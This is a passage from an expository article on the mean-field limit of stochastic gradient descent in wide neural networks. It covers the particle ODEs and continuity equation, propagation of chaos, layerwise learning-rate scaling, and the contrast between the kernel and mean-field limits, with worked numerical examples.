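# The Mean-Field Limit of Stochastic Gradient Descent in Deep Neural Networks

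## From one neuron's update to an equation for all neurons: the case of one hidden layer

The mean-field limit of stochastic gradient descent describes mathematically how a very wide neural network changes during training. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the standard training method, takes a random example at each step and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error on that example. Large networks have billions of weights, too many to follow individually. But when the network is very wide and the steps are very small, a single deterministic equation for the whole population of weights can replace the separate equations. Physicists similarly calculate the pressure of a gas from the distribution of its molecules' speeds, without tracking each molecule.

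Four groups derived this limit in 2018 for networks with one hidden layer. Deeper networks are harder, but most of the ideas needed to analyze them already appear in this simple case.

### The network and one step of training

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, its weights. It takes an input $x$, a list of $d$ numbers such as the pixel values of an image, and returns an output $\hat y(x)$, here a single number. With one hidden layer, $n$ units called neurons each compute a number from the input, and the output is their average:

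$$\hat y(x) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sigma(x;\theta_i).$$

Here $\theta_i$ is the list of neuron $i$'s weights, and $n$ is the width. In the usual case $\theta = (a, w, b)$ and $\sigma(x;\theta) = a\,\varphi(w\cdot x + b)$. The neuron multiplies each input number by a weight, adds the results and an offset $b$ to get its pre-activation, applies a fixed nonlinear function $\varphi$, and scales the result by $a$. A common choice is $\varphi(z) = \max(0,z)$, the rectified linear unit or ReLU. The weights form two layers, with $w$ and $b$ applied before the nonlinearity and $a$ after it, so the depth is $L=2$ and much of the literature calls this a two-layer network.

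Training examples are pairs $(x,y)$, for instance an image and the correct label for it, drawn from some data distribution. The squared error on one example is $\tfrac12(\hat y(x)-y)^2$, and the population loss is its average over the whole data distribution,

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta_1,\dots,\theta_n) = \mathbb{E}\left[\tfrac12\big(\hat y(x)-y\big)^2\right],$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ stands for that average. A low population loss means good predictions on examples that never came up in training. Nobody can compute it in practice, because the data distribution is unknown and only samples from it are available. SGD gets by with one sample at a time. At step $k$ it draws a fresh example $(x_k,y_k)$, computes the gradient of the error on that example alone (the list of partial derivatives, which points in the direction of steepest increase), and moves the weights a short way in the opposite direction.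 Mei, Montanari and Nguyen (2018), in *A Mean Field View of the Landscape of Two-Layer Neural Networks*, assume that no example ever comes up twice, and argue that this is close to the truth in large applications, where training visits each example at most a few times.

Now take the weights of neuron $i$. They enter the output through one term of the sum, with a factor $1/n$ in front, so the chain rule gives a gradient of $\frac1n(\hat y(x_k)-y_k)\nabla_\theta\sigma(x_k;\theta_i)$. A learning rate of $n\varepsilon$ cancels the $1/n$, and the update becomes

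$$\theta_i^{k+1} = \theta_i^k - \varepsilon\,\big(\hat y_k(x_k)-y_k\big)\,\nabla_\theta\sigma(x_k;\theta_i^k).$$

The small number $\varepsilon$ is the step size. The last factor depends only on neuron $i$'s own weights and the example. The bracket is the error of the whole network, which is the same for every neuron. The other $n-1$ neurons affect neuron $i$'s update only through this error.

### Three neurons, one example

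To illustrate with a small calculation, let $x$ be a single number, drop the offset, and use ReLU neurons, $\sigma(x;a,w) = a\max(0,wx)$. The training example is $x=2$, $y=3$, and the step size is $\varepsilon = 0.05$. When $wx$ is positive, the gradient of $\sigma$ is $wx$ with respect to $a$ and $ax$ with respect to $w$.

| Neuron | $(a,w)$ before | Contribution $\sigma$ | Gradient of $\sigma$ | $(a,w)$ after |
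|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 1) | 2 | (2, 2) | (1.2, 1.2) |
| 2 | (2, 1) | 4 | (2, 4) | (2.2, 1.4) |
| 3 | (−1, 1.5) | −3 | (3, −2) | (−0.7, 1.3) |

The contributions average to $(2+4-3)/3 = 1$ and the target is 3, so the error is $1-3=-2$, and every neuron moves by $-0.05\times(-2)=0.1$ times its own gradient. This step raises the output from 1 to about 2.41.

If we replace neurons 2 and 3 with quite different ones, $(0.5, 2)$ and $(-1, 0.5)$, they contribute 2 and −1. The output is still 1, the error is still −2, and neuron 1 still moves to $(1.2, 1.2)$. If we instead keep the original neuron 2 and change neuron 3 to $(1, 1.5)$, which contributes 3, the output is 3, the error is zero, and neuron 1 doesn't move.

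One step later, however, the original network outputs 2.41 and the one with the replaced neurons outputs 2.04, so from here on neuron 1 follows different paths in the two networks. The current output determines the current update, but predicting the next output requires knowing where all the neurons are. It doesn't require knowing which neuron is where, since swapping the labels of two neurons leaves the average unchanged.

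The empirical measure holds exactly this information. It is the distribution that puts mass $1/n$ on the weights of each neuron,

$$\hat\rho_k = \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\delta_{\theta_i^k},$$

where $\delta_\theta$ is a unit of mass sitting at the point $\theta$. One can picture $n$ dots of equal weight in a space with one axis for each weight of a neuron. The network's output is an integral against this distribution,

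$$\hat y(x) = \int\sigma(x;\theta)\,\hat\rho_k(d\theta),$$

which is the same average in another notation and holds exactly at any width. So the update of a neuron depends on three things: its own weights, the example and the empirical measure.

### From the update to an equation

*Mean Field Limit of the Learning Dynamics of Multilayer Neural Networks* (Nguyen, 2019) derives the limit from here with a short heuristic argument.

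Start with the step size. Let training time be $t=k\varepsilon$, so that one unit of time contains $1/\varepsilon$ steps. When $\varepsilon$ is tiny, the weights barely move during a stretch of time that already contains a great many examples, and the random pushes from those examples add up to their average over the data distribution. The jumpy update turns into a smooth equation of motion for each neuron,

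$$\frac{d\theta_i}{dt} = -\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\big(\hat y(x;\hat\rho_t)-y\big)\nabla_\theta\sigma(x;\theta_i)\Big],\qquad i=1,\dots,n.$$

These are the particle ODEs (ordinary differential equations), and they still describe a network of finite width.

If the initial weights are independent draws from a distribution $\rho_0$, the law of large numbers makes the average over neurons close to an integral against $\rho_0$ when the width $n$ is large. The heuristic assumes that the same holds at every later time, and replaces the random measure $\hat\rho_t$ with a deterministic $\rho_t$. This step needs a proof. The law of large numbers assumes independent draws, and the neurons are no longer independent once training has begun, because they have all responded to the same errors. Araújo, Oliveira and Yukimura (2019), in *A Mean-Field Limit for Certain Deep Neural Networks*, point out that the assumption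 is at least self-consistent: if the measure were deterministic, no neuron's path would depend on any other's, so the neurons would stay independent and the law of large numbers would continue to apply.

Symmetry does the rest. All the neurons obey the same equation and start from the same distribution, so at time $t$ they all have the same distribution, and that distribution has to be $\rho_t$ itself. The index $i$ is now superfluous:

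$$\frac{d\theta_t}{dt} = -\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\big(\hat y(x;\rho_t)-y\big)\nabla_\theta\sigma(x;\theta_t)\Big],\qquad \theta_0\sim\rho_0,\qquad \rho_t=\mathrm{Law}(\theta_t).$$

Here $\theta_t$ holds the weights of one typical neuron, $\sim$ means "is a random draw from", and $\mathrm{Law}(\theta_t)$ is the probability distribution of $\theta_t$. The network's output is $\hat y(x;\rho_t)=\int\sigma(x;\theta)\rho_t(d\theta)$. The expectation $\mathbb{E}$ averages over examples $(x,y)$ with the neuron's weights held fixed. The equation no longer contains $n$ or $\varepsilon$, and the only remaining randomness is in the neuron's initial weights.

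### The continuity equation

The same limit has a second form, which follows the whole population. Write $v(\theta;\rho)$ for the right-hand side above, the velocity of a neuron with weights $\theta$ when the population is $\rho$. Then

$$\frac{\partial\rho_t}{\partial t} = -\nabla_\theta\cdot\big(\rho_t\,v(\theta;\rho_t)\big).$$

This is a continuity equation, which describes a fluid that is neither created nor destroyed. If each neuron has a single weight, the share of neurons whose weight lies in a short interval changes only when neurons cross the ends of the interval. The flow past a point is the density there times the velocity there, so the share grows if more flows in on the left than out on the right. With many weights per neuron, the divergence $\nabla_\theta\cdot$ sums the net outflow along every coordinate.

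Two features of the equation matter later. Mass moves only along continuous paths, so if the population sits in two separate clumps, the share in each clump can't change for as long as they stay apart. And the velocity contains $\rho_t$ through the output, which makes the equation nonlinear. (It also describes steepest descent of the population loss, for a suitable notion of distance between distributions, the Wasserstein distance.)

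Rotskoff and Vanden-Eijnden (2018), in *Trainability and Accuracy of Neural Networks*, derive the continuity equation in a few lines. Take any smooth function $\chi$ of the weights and ask how its average over the neurons changes. By the chain rule,

$$\frac{d}{dt}\,\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\chi(\theta_i) = \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\nabla\chi(\theta_i)\cdot v(\theta_i;\hat\rho_t) = \int\nabla\chi(\theta)\cdot v(\theta;\hat\rho_t)\,\hat\rho_t(d\theta).$$

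If this holds for every $\chi$, the continuity equation holds in the weak sense, which also covers distributions made of isolated points. The calculation doesn't require a large $n$, so the empirical measure of a seven-neuron network that follows the particle ODEs solves exactly the same equation as the infinite network. Only the starting distribution differs, with seven points for the finite network and the smooth $\rho_0$ for the infinite one.

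For the particle ODEs, we therefore need to show that two solutions that start close together stay close together. In *On the Global Convergence of Gradient Descent for Over-parameterized Models*, Chizat and Bach (2018) prove a many-particle theorem of this kind. If the empirical measures at time zero converge as the width grows, then the empirical measures at later times converge to the solution that starts from the initial limit. For SGD itself, we also have to account for the noise from the individual examples.

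### A particle that depends on its own distribution

In the equation for the typical neuron, the velocity at time $t$ depends on $\rho_t$, the distribution of the equation's own solution at that time, whereas an ordinary equation of motion has a velocity field that is given in advance. A random process of this kind is called a McKean-Vlasov process, after Henry McKean, who introduced such processes in 1966, and the physicist Anatoly Vlasov. Araújo and colleagues note that the name strictly applies only when fresh random noise also acts on the process over time, but the literature on neural networks uses it with or without such noise.

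The simplest case can be solved completely. Let $x$ and $\theta$ be single numbers and let each neuron be linear, $\sigma(x;\theta)=\theta x$. The output is then $m_t x$, where $m_t$ is the mean weight of the population. With $s=\mathbb{E}[x^2]$ and $c=\mathbb{E}[xy]$, the velocity works out to

$$v = c - s\,m_t.$$

Each neuron's velocity depends only on the population's mean, not on the neuron's own weight. The distribution therefore shifts without changing shape, and its mean approaches $c/s$, the best possible slope, with the gap shrinking like $e^{-st}$.

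In general no such formula exists, and it isn't obvious that the circular definition has a solution. In *Mean Field Analysis of Neural Networks*, Sirignano and Spiliopoulos (2018) treat it as a fixed-point problem. They start with a guess of how the distribution evolves over time and compute the network outputs that the guess implies. A particle that starts at random and moves under those outputs has a distribution at each moment, and these distributions together form a new guess. A solution is an evolution that this procedure returns unchanged, and they prove that exactly one exists.

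### Propagation of chaos

The heuristic assumed that neurons stay nearly independent. The theorem that justifies this assumption is called propagation of chaos, a term Mark Kac introduced in the kinetic theory of gases. "Chaos" here means statistical independence, not sensitivity to initial conditions, and "propagation" means that particles that start out independent stay nearly independent over time.

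Sirignano and Spiliopoulos prove that for any fixed number of neurons, say five, the joint distribution of their weights at time $t$ converges to that of five independent draws from $\rho_t$ as the width $n$ grows. Because the number must stay fixed, the theorem does not cover the joint distribution of all $n$ neurons.

The linear example shows how fast the dependence fades. Let the $n$ initial weights be independent with variance $\tau^2$, and let them follow the particle ODEs. Solving these gives a covariance between any two weights at time $t$ of

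$$-\frac{\tau^2}{n}\left(1-e^{-2st}\right).$$

It is zero at the start and never exceeds $\tau^2/n$ in size. The sign makes sense because a neuron that starts with a high weight raises the average a little, so the others need to rise slightly less. The effect is visible with ten neurons and negligible with a million.

Neurons in a real network depend on each other because each contributes a share of $1/n$ to the same output, an effect that vanishes as the network gets wider. They also train on the same random examples, which creates a dependence that vanishes as the steps get smaller. The proof by Mei and colleagues handles both effects by pairing each neuron with an imaginary twin. The twin starts from the same weights but moves with the velocity of the limit, $v(\theta;\rho_t)$, regardless of what the actual network does. The twins don't influence each other, so they are independent at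 all times and their common distribution is exactly $\rho_t$.

The last step is to bound the distance between a neuron and its twin. Some of this distance comes from the discrete steps, the randomness of the examples, and the use of $n$ twins as a finite sample of $\rho_t$. These three errors shrink as $\varepsilon$ falls and $n$ grows. The rest comes from feedback, because neurons that have already drifted from their twins make the output slightly wrong, which pushes them further away. Grönwall's inequality, a standard bound for quantities that grow at most in proportion to their own size, bounds the resulting growth over any fixed stretch of training time. *Uniform-in-Time Weak Propagation-of-Chaos in Shallow Neural Networks* (2026) still starts by comparing the real neurons with copies that move with the limiting velocity.

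### The four papers of 2018

Mei and colleagues posted their preprint in April 2018, and the three other papers followed in May. All four arrive at the same kind of equation but prove different results.

| Paper | Training rule | Result on the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Mei and colleagues | SGD, fresh example each step, squared error | Proof, with explicit error bounds |
| Rotskoff and Vanden-Eijnden | Exact gradient first, then SGD | Formal derivation, including the size of the fluctuations |
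| Chizat and Bach | Exact gradient in continuous time, general smooth loss | Proof, as a step towards a theorem on reaching the lowest loss |
| Sirignano and Spiliopoulos | SGD, fresh example each step, squared error | Proof, with propagation of chaos as a separate theorem |

The proofs for SGD come from Mei and colleagues and from Sirignano and Spiliopoulos. Rotskoff and Vanden-Eijnden say they rely on formal asymptotic arguments, though they expected rigorous proofs to be within reach. Chizat and Bach don't treat SGD directly, but study a continuous-time flow that they regard as an idealization of ordinary training.

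The two SGD theorems make different assumptions. Mei and colleagues require a bounded $\sigma$ and bounded labels, among other regularity conditions, but they let the width and the step size go to their limits almost independently. They need only that $n/\log(n/\varepsilon)$ grows without bound and $\varepsilon\log(n/\varepsilon)$ goes to zero, which rules out only extreme combinations, such as a step size that is exponentially small in the width. Sirignano and Spiliopoulos fix the step size at a constant divided by $n$, so the number of steps grows in proportion to the width. Their conditions on the data are milder, since labels and inputs need only have finite fourth moments. They also allow the gradient of the network to be unbounded, which matters because the gradient with respect to $w$ contains the factor $a$, which can be large.

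The deterministic limit is also the same if each SGD step includes an extra random perturbation that shrinks fast enough as the width grows. This is a theorem by Descours, Guillin, Michel and Nectoux, which *Fluctuations of Nonlinear Observables in Mean Field Neural Network Training* (2026) takes as its starting point.

Both SGD papers also report experiments, but only the first compares SGD with a numerical solution of the equation. Mei and colleagues trained a network of 800 neurons to tell apart two clouds of points in 40 dimensions, both centred at the origin, one wider than the other. The problem favours no direction, so a population of neurons that starts out symmetric stays symmetric, and it's enough to track the distribution of the weight vectors' lengths. That reduces the continuity equation to one dimension, which makes it easy to solve numerically. The histograms from SGD closely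 matched the solution at successive stages of training. This comparison tests the equation directly, since the equation predicts how the entire distribution changes over time.

Sirignano and Spiliopoulos trained networks with 1,000, 10,000, 100,000 and 250,000 neurons on MNIST, a standard set of 60,000 images of handwritten digits. The trained output weights had nearly identical distributions at the three largest widths. These networks had a softmax output, which gives a probability for each digit, while the theorem covers only a single output with squared error. So the limit seems to hold somewhat beyond the proven cases. But agreement between widths shows only that some limiting distribution exists, and doesn't test whether the equation predicts it correctly.

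## How outputs and learning rates must be scaled with width

With one hidden layer, averaging the neurons and letting the learning rate grow with the width keeps the limit finite. A deeper network averages at more than one layer, and its weights don't all occupy equivalent positions, so a single learning rate doesn't work for all of them.

### A network that averages at every layer

In a fully connected network, every neuron receives a signal from every neuron in the layer below. With $L$ layers of weights and $n_i$ neurons in layer $i$, the pre-activations are

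$$h_1(j) = w_1(j)\cdot x,\qquad h_i(j) = \frac{1}{n_{i-1}}\sum_{k=1}^{n_{i-1}} w_i(k,j)\,\varphi\big(h_{i-1}(k)\big)\quad (i=2,\dots,L),$$

and the output is $\hat y(x)=h_L(1)$, since the top layer has a single neuron. Here $w_1(j)$ is the list of weights that neuron $j$ applies to the input, and $w_i(k,j)$ is the weight on the connection from neuron $k$ in layer $i-1$ to neuron $j$ in layer $i$. The formulas omit offsets. The first layer needs no division, because the number of input coordinates stays fixed while the widths grow. For $L=2$ this is the network of the previous section.

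*A Rigorous Framework for the Mean Field Limit of Multilayer Neural Networks* (Nguyen and Pham, 2021) uses this set-up and extends it to convolutional networks, which slide small filters across an image. The size of the initial weights doesn't depend on the width, so their average doesn't grow as the layer gets wider. A quantity that neither grows nor shrinks with the width is "of order one". The mean-field scaling consists of these divisions and the learning rates that compensate for them.

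### Backpropagation through three layers of weights

To find the right learning rates we need the size of each gradient. Backpropagation computes gradients by applying the chain rule from the output back to the input. For $L=3$, that is, two hidden layers, Nguyen works through the steps. Write $w_3(j)$ for the last-layer weight of neuron $j$. Then

$$\frac{\partial\hat y}{\partial w_3(j)} = \frac{1}{n_2}\,\varphi(h_2(j)),\qquad \frac{\partial\hat y}{\partial h_2(j)} = \frac{1}{n_2}\,w_3(j)\,\varphi'(h_2(j)).$$

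The weight $w_2(k,j)$ affects the output only through $h_2(j)$, where it has a factor $1/n_1$ in front, so

$$\frac{\partial\hat y}{\partial w_2(k,j)} = \frac{1}{n_1 n_2}\,w_3(j)\,\varphi'(h_2(j))\,\varphi(h_1(k)).$$

A first-layer weight affects every neuron in the second hidden layer, and its gradient adds up all of these effects:

$$\frac{\partial\hat y}{\partial w_1(k)} = \frac{1}{n_1}\left[\frac{1}{n_2}\sum_{j=1}^{n_2} w_3(j)\,\varphi'(h_2(j))\,w_2(k,j)\right]\varphi'(h_1(k))\,x.$$

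The bracket is an average over $n_2$ neurons, so it contributes no further power of the width. If all hidden layers have width $n$, the gradients are therefore of order $1/n$ in the first and last layers and of order $1/n^2$ between the hidden layers. (The bracket can be much smaller than order one if its terms cancel, as happens when the initial weights are independent with mean zero. A later section covers the consequences.)

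The difference comes from the number of paths from a weight to the output. A weight between the two hidden layers carries one of the $n_1$ inputs to a single second-layer neuron, which is one of $n_2$ neurons contributing to the output. A first-layer weight also affects only one of the $n_1$ inputs to each second-layer neuron, but it affects all $n_2$ of those neurons.

The gradient of a weight between hidden layers scales as $1/(n_{i-1}n_i)$, however many layers lie above it. In the general formula of Araújo and colleagues, the gradient of a weight sums over all paths from its neuron to the output, and the factors $1/n$ along the way turn that sum into an average.

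### One learning rate freezes the network

Suppose both hidden layers have 1,000 neurons, the error is of order one, and every weight has a learning rate of 1. In one step, a weight in the first or last layer moves by about $10^{-3}$, and a weight between the hidden layers moves by about $10^{-6}$. After 1,000 steps, the first- and last-layer weights have moved by about 1 and the weights between the hidden layers by about 0.001. The same number of steps at width 10,000 moves them by only about 0.1 and 0.00001. As the width grows, a fixed number of steps changes the weights less and less.

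A larger learning rate shared by all layers can't fix this. A rate of $n\varepsilon$ moves the outer weights by about $\varepsilon$ per step, as it should, but the middle weights, which number $n^2$ compared with $n$ in the last layer, still move $n$ times more slowly and stay frozen in the limit. A rate of $n^2\varepsilon$ trains the middle weights properly, but then the outer weights jump by $n\varepsilon$ per step. With $n=1{,}000$ and $\varepsilon=0.01$, that is a jump of about 10 for weights that started near 1.

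Each layer therefore needs its own learning rate. Nguyen multiplies each gradient by the inverse of its order and then applies the same small step size $\varepsilon$ everywhere:

| Weights | Gradient | Learning rate | Movement per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| First layer | $1/n_1$ | $\varepsilon n_1$ | $\varepsilon$ |
| Between hidden layers | $1/(n_{i-1}n_i)$ | $\varepsilon n_{i-1}n_i$ | $\varepsilon$ |
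| Last layer | $1/n_{L-1}$ | $\varepsilon n_{L-1}$ | $\varepsilon$ |

All layers now share the training time $t=k\varepsilon$, and in one unit of time every weight moves by an amount of order one.

These rates look extreme partly because of the notation. Standard code doesn't divide by the width, so the factor $1/n$ has to go into the weights. *Towards a General Theory of Infinite-Width Limits of Neural Classifiers* (Golikov, 2020) uses the rule that dividing a weight by some factor requires dividing its learning rate by the square of that factor. An ordinary three-layer network with hidden layers of equal width $n$ that follows the mean-field scaling then has learning rates of $\varepsilon n$, $\varepsilon$ and $\varepsilon/n$ from first layer to last, and initial weights of order $1$, $1/n$ and $1/n$. These initial weights are much smaller than usual, and the maximal update parametrization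 (μP) changes that.

### The rates of Sirignano and Spiliopoulos

Sirignano and Spiliopoulos (2020), in *Mean Field Analysis of Deep Neural Networks*, reach the same scaling in a different notation. Their two hidden layers have $N_1$ and $N_2$ neurons, and the learning rates are $1$ for the first layer of weights, $N_2$ for the second and $N_2/N_1$ for the last. Multiplying each rate by the size of its gradient gives the movement per step:

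- first layer: $1\times\dfrac{1}{N_1}=\dfrac{1}{N_1}$
- second layer: $N_2\times\dfrac{1}{N_1N_2}=\dfrac{1}{N_1}$
- last layer: $\dfrac{N_2}{N_1}\times\dfrac{1}{N_2}=\dfrac{1}{N_1}$

So every weight moves by order $1/N_1$, and these are Nguyen's rates with $\varepsilon=1/N_1$. With $N_1=1{,}000$ and $N_2=500$, the rates are 1, 500 and 0.5. The second layer has the largest learning rate, and Sirignano and Spiliopoulos write that it trains faster than the others, but its weights move at the same speed as theirs.

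For three hidden layers, the same calculation gives rates of $1$, $N_2$, $N_2N_3/N_1$ and $N_3/N_1$. The paper's worked example gives the second rate as $N_2N_3$, but its general formula gives $N_2$. The $N_2N_3$ looks like an error, because it would make those weights move $N_3$ times too fast.

They also tested the scaled learning rates on CIFAR-10, a set of 60,000 small colour photographs in ten classes. The network had eight convolution layers with 64 channels each, followed by two fully connected layers of 500 units, and every layer had the factor $1/N_\ell$. It reached a high test accuracy with the scaled rates, but with standard SGD and unscaled learning rates it didn't train and its accuracy stayed very low.

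This is what we would expect from the gradient sizes. Between the two 500-unit layers, the gradient of a single weight is of order $1/250{,}000$, so an ordinary learning rate barely changes the weight. But the experiment compares only two settings, and neither uses the same large learning rate for all layers. We therefore can't tell whether the network failed because its middle layers learned more slowly than the others or because every layer learned too slowly. The experiment also doesn't test the limiting equations, which the paper proves in full only for two fully connected hidden layers.

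### Freezing the first and last layers

Araújo and colleagues instead deal with the mismatch by multiplying the gradients of the weights between hidden layers by $N^2$, where $N$ is the common width, and by leaving the first and last layers untrained at their random initial weights. The first layer therefore acts as a fixed set of random features of the input.

The reason is technical. If the outer layers trained at the same rate $N^2$, they would move $N$ times faster than the middle of the network, and infinitely faster in the limit. One would then have to show that the outer weights settle almost instantly after each small change in the middle, and find where they settle. Araújo and colleagues say they lacked the techniques to do this.

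They didn't think freezing the outer layers was essential, and expected their results to carry over to networks with a separate learning rate for each layer, though they hadn't checked this carefully. Nguyen and Pham later proved a limit in which all layers train, using compensating rates of this kind. So the mean-field limit doesn't require freezing the outer layers, which was a way to avoid a difficulty in the proof.

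### Dividing by √n: the kernel limit

Another choice is to divide each sum by $\sqrt n$ instead of $n$. This is natural when the initial weights are random with mean zero, because each sum is then typically of size $\sqrt n$, and dividing by $\sqrt n$ makes the initial output of order one. This scaling leads to the kernel limit, in which training behaves very differently.

In a network with one hidden layer, dividing the output by $\sqrt n$ gives each weight a gradient of order $1/\sqrt n$. With a learning rate that doesn't depend on $n$, each weight then moves by order $1/\sqrt n$ in one unit of time. The output still changes by order one, because the $n$ movements all push it in the same direction. They add up to $n\times 1/\sqrt n=\sqrt n$, and dividing by $\sqrt n$ leaves 1. Under the mean-field scaling, each movement is of order one, so they add up to $n$, and dividing by $n$ also leaves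 1. The output therefore changes at a similar rate under both scalings, but the weights move much farther under the mean-field scaling. Golikov makes the same estimates of weight movement in a network of width $d$, $d^{-1/2}$ and order one, and supports his power-law estimates with numerical experiments.

In a deeper network, weights between hidden layers move even less. Their gradient has a factor $1/\sqrt n$ from each of two layers, so they move by order $1/n$. A pre-activation sums $n$ of these movements and divides by $\sqrt n$, so it moves by order $1/\sqrt n$. At width 10,000, the movements in one unit of training time are roughly these:

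| Quantity | Division by $\sqrt n$ | Division by $n$, layerwise rates |
|---|---|---|
| First- or last-layer weight | 0.01 | 1 |
| Weight between hidden layers | 0.0001 | 1 |
| Pre-activation | 0.01 | 1 |
| Output | 1 | 1 |

*Depthwise Hyperparameter Transfer in Residual Networks* (2023) gives a rule that covers both columns. Dividing the output of a network with $1/\sqrt N$ scaling by an extra factor $\gamma$, and multiplying the learning rate by $\gamma^2$ to compensate, makes the pre-activations move at a rate of order $\gamma/\sqrt N$. This rate vanishes as the width $N$ grows if $\gamma$ is constant, and is of order one if $\gamma=\sqrt N$, as in the mean-field limit and μP. If $\gamma$ grows faster than $\sqrt N$, the rate diverges and training in discrete steps becomes unstable.

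### Why the kernel stays fixed

The word "kernel" refers to a function that measures how strongly training on one input affects the output at another. Golikov writes it out for one hidden layer. In the notation used here,

$$\Theta_t(x,x') = \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\Big[\varphi(w_i\cdot x)\,\varphi(w_i\cdot x') + a_i^2\,\varphi'(w_i\cdot x)\,\varphi'(w_i\cdot x')\;x\cdot x'\Big],$$

$$\frac{d\hat y_t(x')}{dt} = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[(\hat y_t(x)-y)\,\Theta_t(x,x')\big].$$

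Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler introduced this function in 2018 as the neural tangent kernel. The two equations hold under either scaling, given the matching learning rates, and the kernel starts at the same value for the same initial weights. But under $1/\sqrt n$ scaling each weight moves by only $1/\sqrt n$, so every term in the sum stays almost where it was, and $\Theta_t$ becomes constant in time as $n$ grows. The equation for the output is then linear. Training only adds to the initial output a weighted sum of the fixed functions $\Theta(x,\cdot)$, one for each training input $x$, which makes it regression with a fixed kernel.

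The three-neuron example of the previous section shows how the kernel changes under mean-field scaling. At $x=x'=2$, its three terms are 8, 20 and 13, with an average of 13.7. With an error of $-2$ and a step size of 0.05, the rise in the output predicted from the kernel is $0.05\times2\times13.7\approx1.37$, and the actual rise was 1.41. After this step the kernel is 15.8. In a network of width 10,000 with $1/\sqrt n$ scaling, the same error would move each weight only a hundredth as far, and the kernel would hardly change.

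A network's features are the values its hidden neurons compute from an input. A ReLU neuron responds to inputs on one side of a boundary that its weights determine. In the kernel limit these boundaries stay where the random initial weights put them, and the network fits the data by combining the features it already has. In the mean-field limit the boundaries can move during training to help distinguish the examples. Golikov cites a finding by Arora and colleagues that regression with the neural tangent kernel of a convolutional network performs worse than the corresponding finite network, which suggests that a fixed kernel leaves out some effect of real training.

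### Between the two scalings

One can also divide the output by $n^\gamma$, where $\gamma$ is now an exponent between $\tfrac12$ and 1 rather than the factor above. With one hidden layer and learning rates that keep the output changing at an order-one rate, a weight moves by order $n^{\gamma-1}$, and the random initial output is of order $n^{1/2-\gamma}$. At $\gamma=\tfrac34$ and $n=10{,}000$, both are about 0.1. Golikov shows that the limits of these intermediate scalings differ from both the kernel limit and the mean-field limit. As the width grows, the weight movement shrinks to zero, so the kernel stays fixed, but the initial output vanishes too.

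*Normalization effects on deep neural networks* (Yu and Spiliopoulos, 2022) tested this range on MNIST with two and three hidden layers, giving each layer its own exponent. Test accuracy was best with $\gamma=1$ in every layer. It depended mostly on the exponent of the outermost sum, and the inner exponents mattered less once that was 1. The paper's analysis, with the first hidden layer's width fixed and the second's growing, also finds that the output varies least across random initializations when the outer exponent is 1. For networks with one hidden layer, *Normalization effects on shallow neural networks and related asymptotic expansions* (2020) reports that both training and test accuracy on MNIST rise steadily as $\gamma$ goes from $\tfrac12$ to 1.

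These experiments favour the mean-field end of the range, but handwritten digits are an easy task, and the networks were shallow by current standards. The ranking could also depend on the constants in the learning rates, because the theory specifies how each rate should change with the width but not its overall size.

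## How small steps replace random examples by an average over the data

With layerwise learning rates, every weight in a deep network moves by about $\varepsilon$ per step. The direction of each step depends on a single random example, whereas the particle ODEs contain only an average over the data distribution. When $\varepsilon$ is small, the effects of the random examples average out over many steps. This happens at any width, so the number of neurons can stay fixed and finite throughout the argument.

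### Splitting an update into its mean and the rest

Let $W$ stand for all the weights of the network together, and pick out one weight $w$. Let $G(W;z)$ be the gradient of the error on the example $z=(x,y)$ with respect to $w$, multiplied by the width factors of the previous section. SGD changes the weight by $-\varepsilon\,G(W_k;z_k)$ at step $k$. Now let $g(W)=\mathbb{E}[G(W;z)]$ be the average over the data distribution with the weights held fixed, and call the rest $\xi_k = G(W_k;z_k)-g(W_k)$. The update becomes

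$$w_{k+1} = w_k - \varepsilon\,g(W_k) - \varepsilon\,\xi_k.$$

Since $z_k$ is a fresh draw, independent of everything before step $k$, the remainder $\xi_k$ has mean zero whatever the current weights are. Training up to time $T$ takes $T/\varepsilon$ steps, and adding them up gives

$$w_{T/\varepsilon} = w_0 - \varepsilon\sum_{k}g(W_k) - \varepsilon\sum_{k}\xi_k.$$

The sum of the $g$ terms is a Riemann sum with intervals of length $\varepsilon$. As $\varepsilon$ shrinks, it approaches an integral over time from 0 to $T$.

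The remainders behave differently. Suppose each has variance 1. For $j<k$, the value of $\xi_j$ is already known when SGD draws example $k$, and $\xi_k$ averages to zero regardless of that value, so the two have zero covariance. (They aren't independent, because earlier examples affect the later weights and therefore the size of later remainders. Zero covariance is enough.) The variances then simply add:

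$$\mathrm{Var}\Big(\varepsilon\sum_k\xi_k\Big) = \varepsilon^2\cdot\frac{T}{\varepsilon} = \varepsilon T,$$

and the accumulated noise is typically of size $\sqrt{\varepsilon T}$. Probabilists call a running sum like this, whose next term always has mean zero given the past, a martingale.

With $T=1$ and $\varepsilon=0.01$, SGD makes 100 random pushes of size 0.01. If they all pointed the same way, they would add up to 1, but pushes with random signs mostly cancel and leave about 0.1. At $\varepsilon=0.0001$, there are 10,000 pushes of size 0.0001, which leave about 0.01. So making the step size 100 times smaller reduces the noise only tenfold and takes 100 times as many steps.

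### One weight and two labels

A model with a single weight $\theta$ shows all of this exactly. Let the input always be 1 and let the label be 0 or 2 with equal probability. The update is $\theta\leftarrow\theta-\varepsilon(\theta-y)$. The average label is 1, so the averaged equation is $d\theta/dt = 1-\theta$, and starting from zero its solution is $\theta(t)=1-e^{-t}$. At $t=1$:

| | $\varepsilon=0.01$ | $\varepsilon=0.0001$ |
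|---|---|---|
| Number of steps | 100 | 10,000 |
| Averaged equation | 0.6321 | 0.6321 |
| Mean of $\theta$ under SGD | 0.6340 | 0.6321 |
| Standard deviation of $\theta$ under SGD | 0.066 | 0.0066 |

The standard deviation is somewhat below $\sqrt{\varepsilon T}$ because the pull towards 1 shrinks the effect of the early pushes. The error from discrete steps is about 0.002 at $\varepsilon=0.01$, far smaller than the noise. In general, this error is of order $\varepsilon$, while the noise is of order $\sqrt\varepsilon$.

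The order of the examples also matters less as $\varepsilon$ shrinks. At $\varepsilon=0.01$, a run whose first label is 0 and last label is 2 ends with a weight about 0.013 higher than a run with those two labels swapped, because later steps partly erase the first example's effect. At $\varepsilon=0.0001$, the swap changes the final weight by only 0.00013.

### The particle ODEs of a deep network

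Nguyen and Pham write down the averaged equations for a network with any number of layers. For a fully connected network with squared error and no offsets, the equations use the pre-activations $h_i(j)$ and a matching set of error signals, which backpropagation computes from the output downwards:

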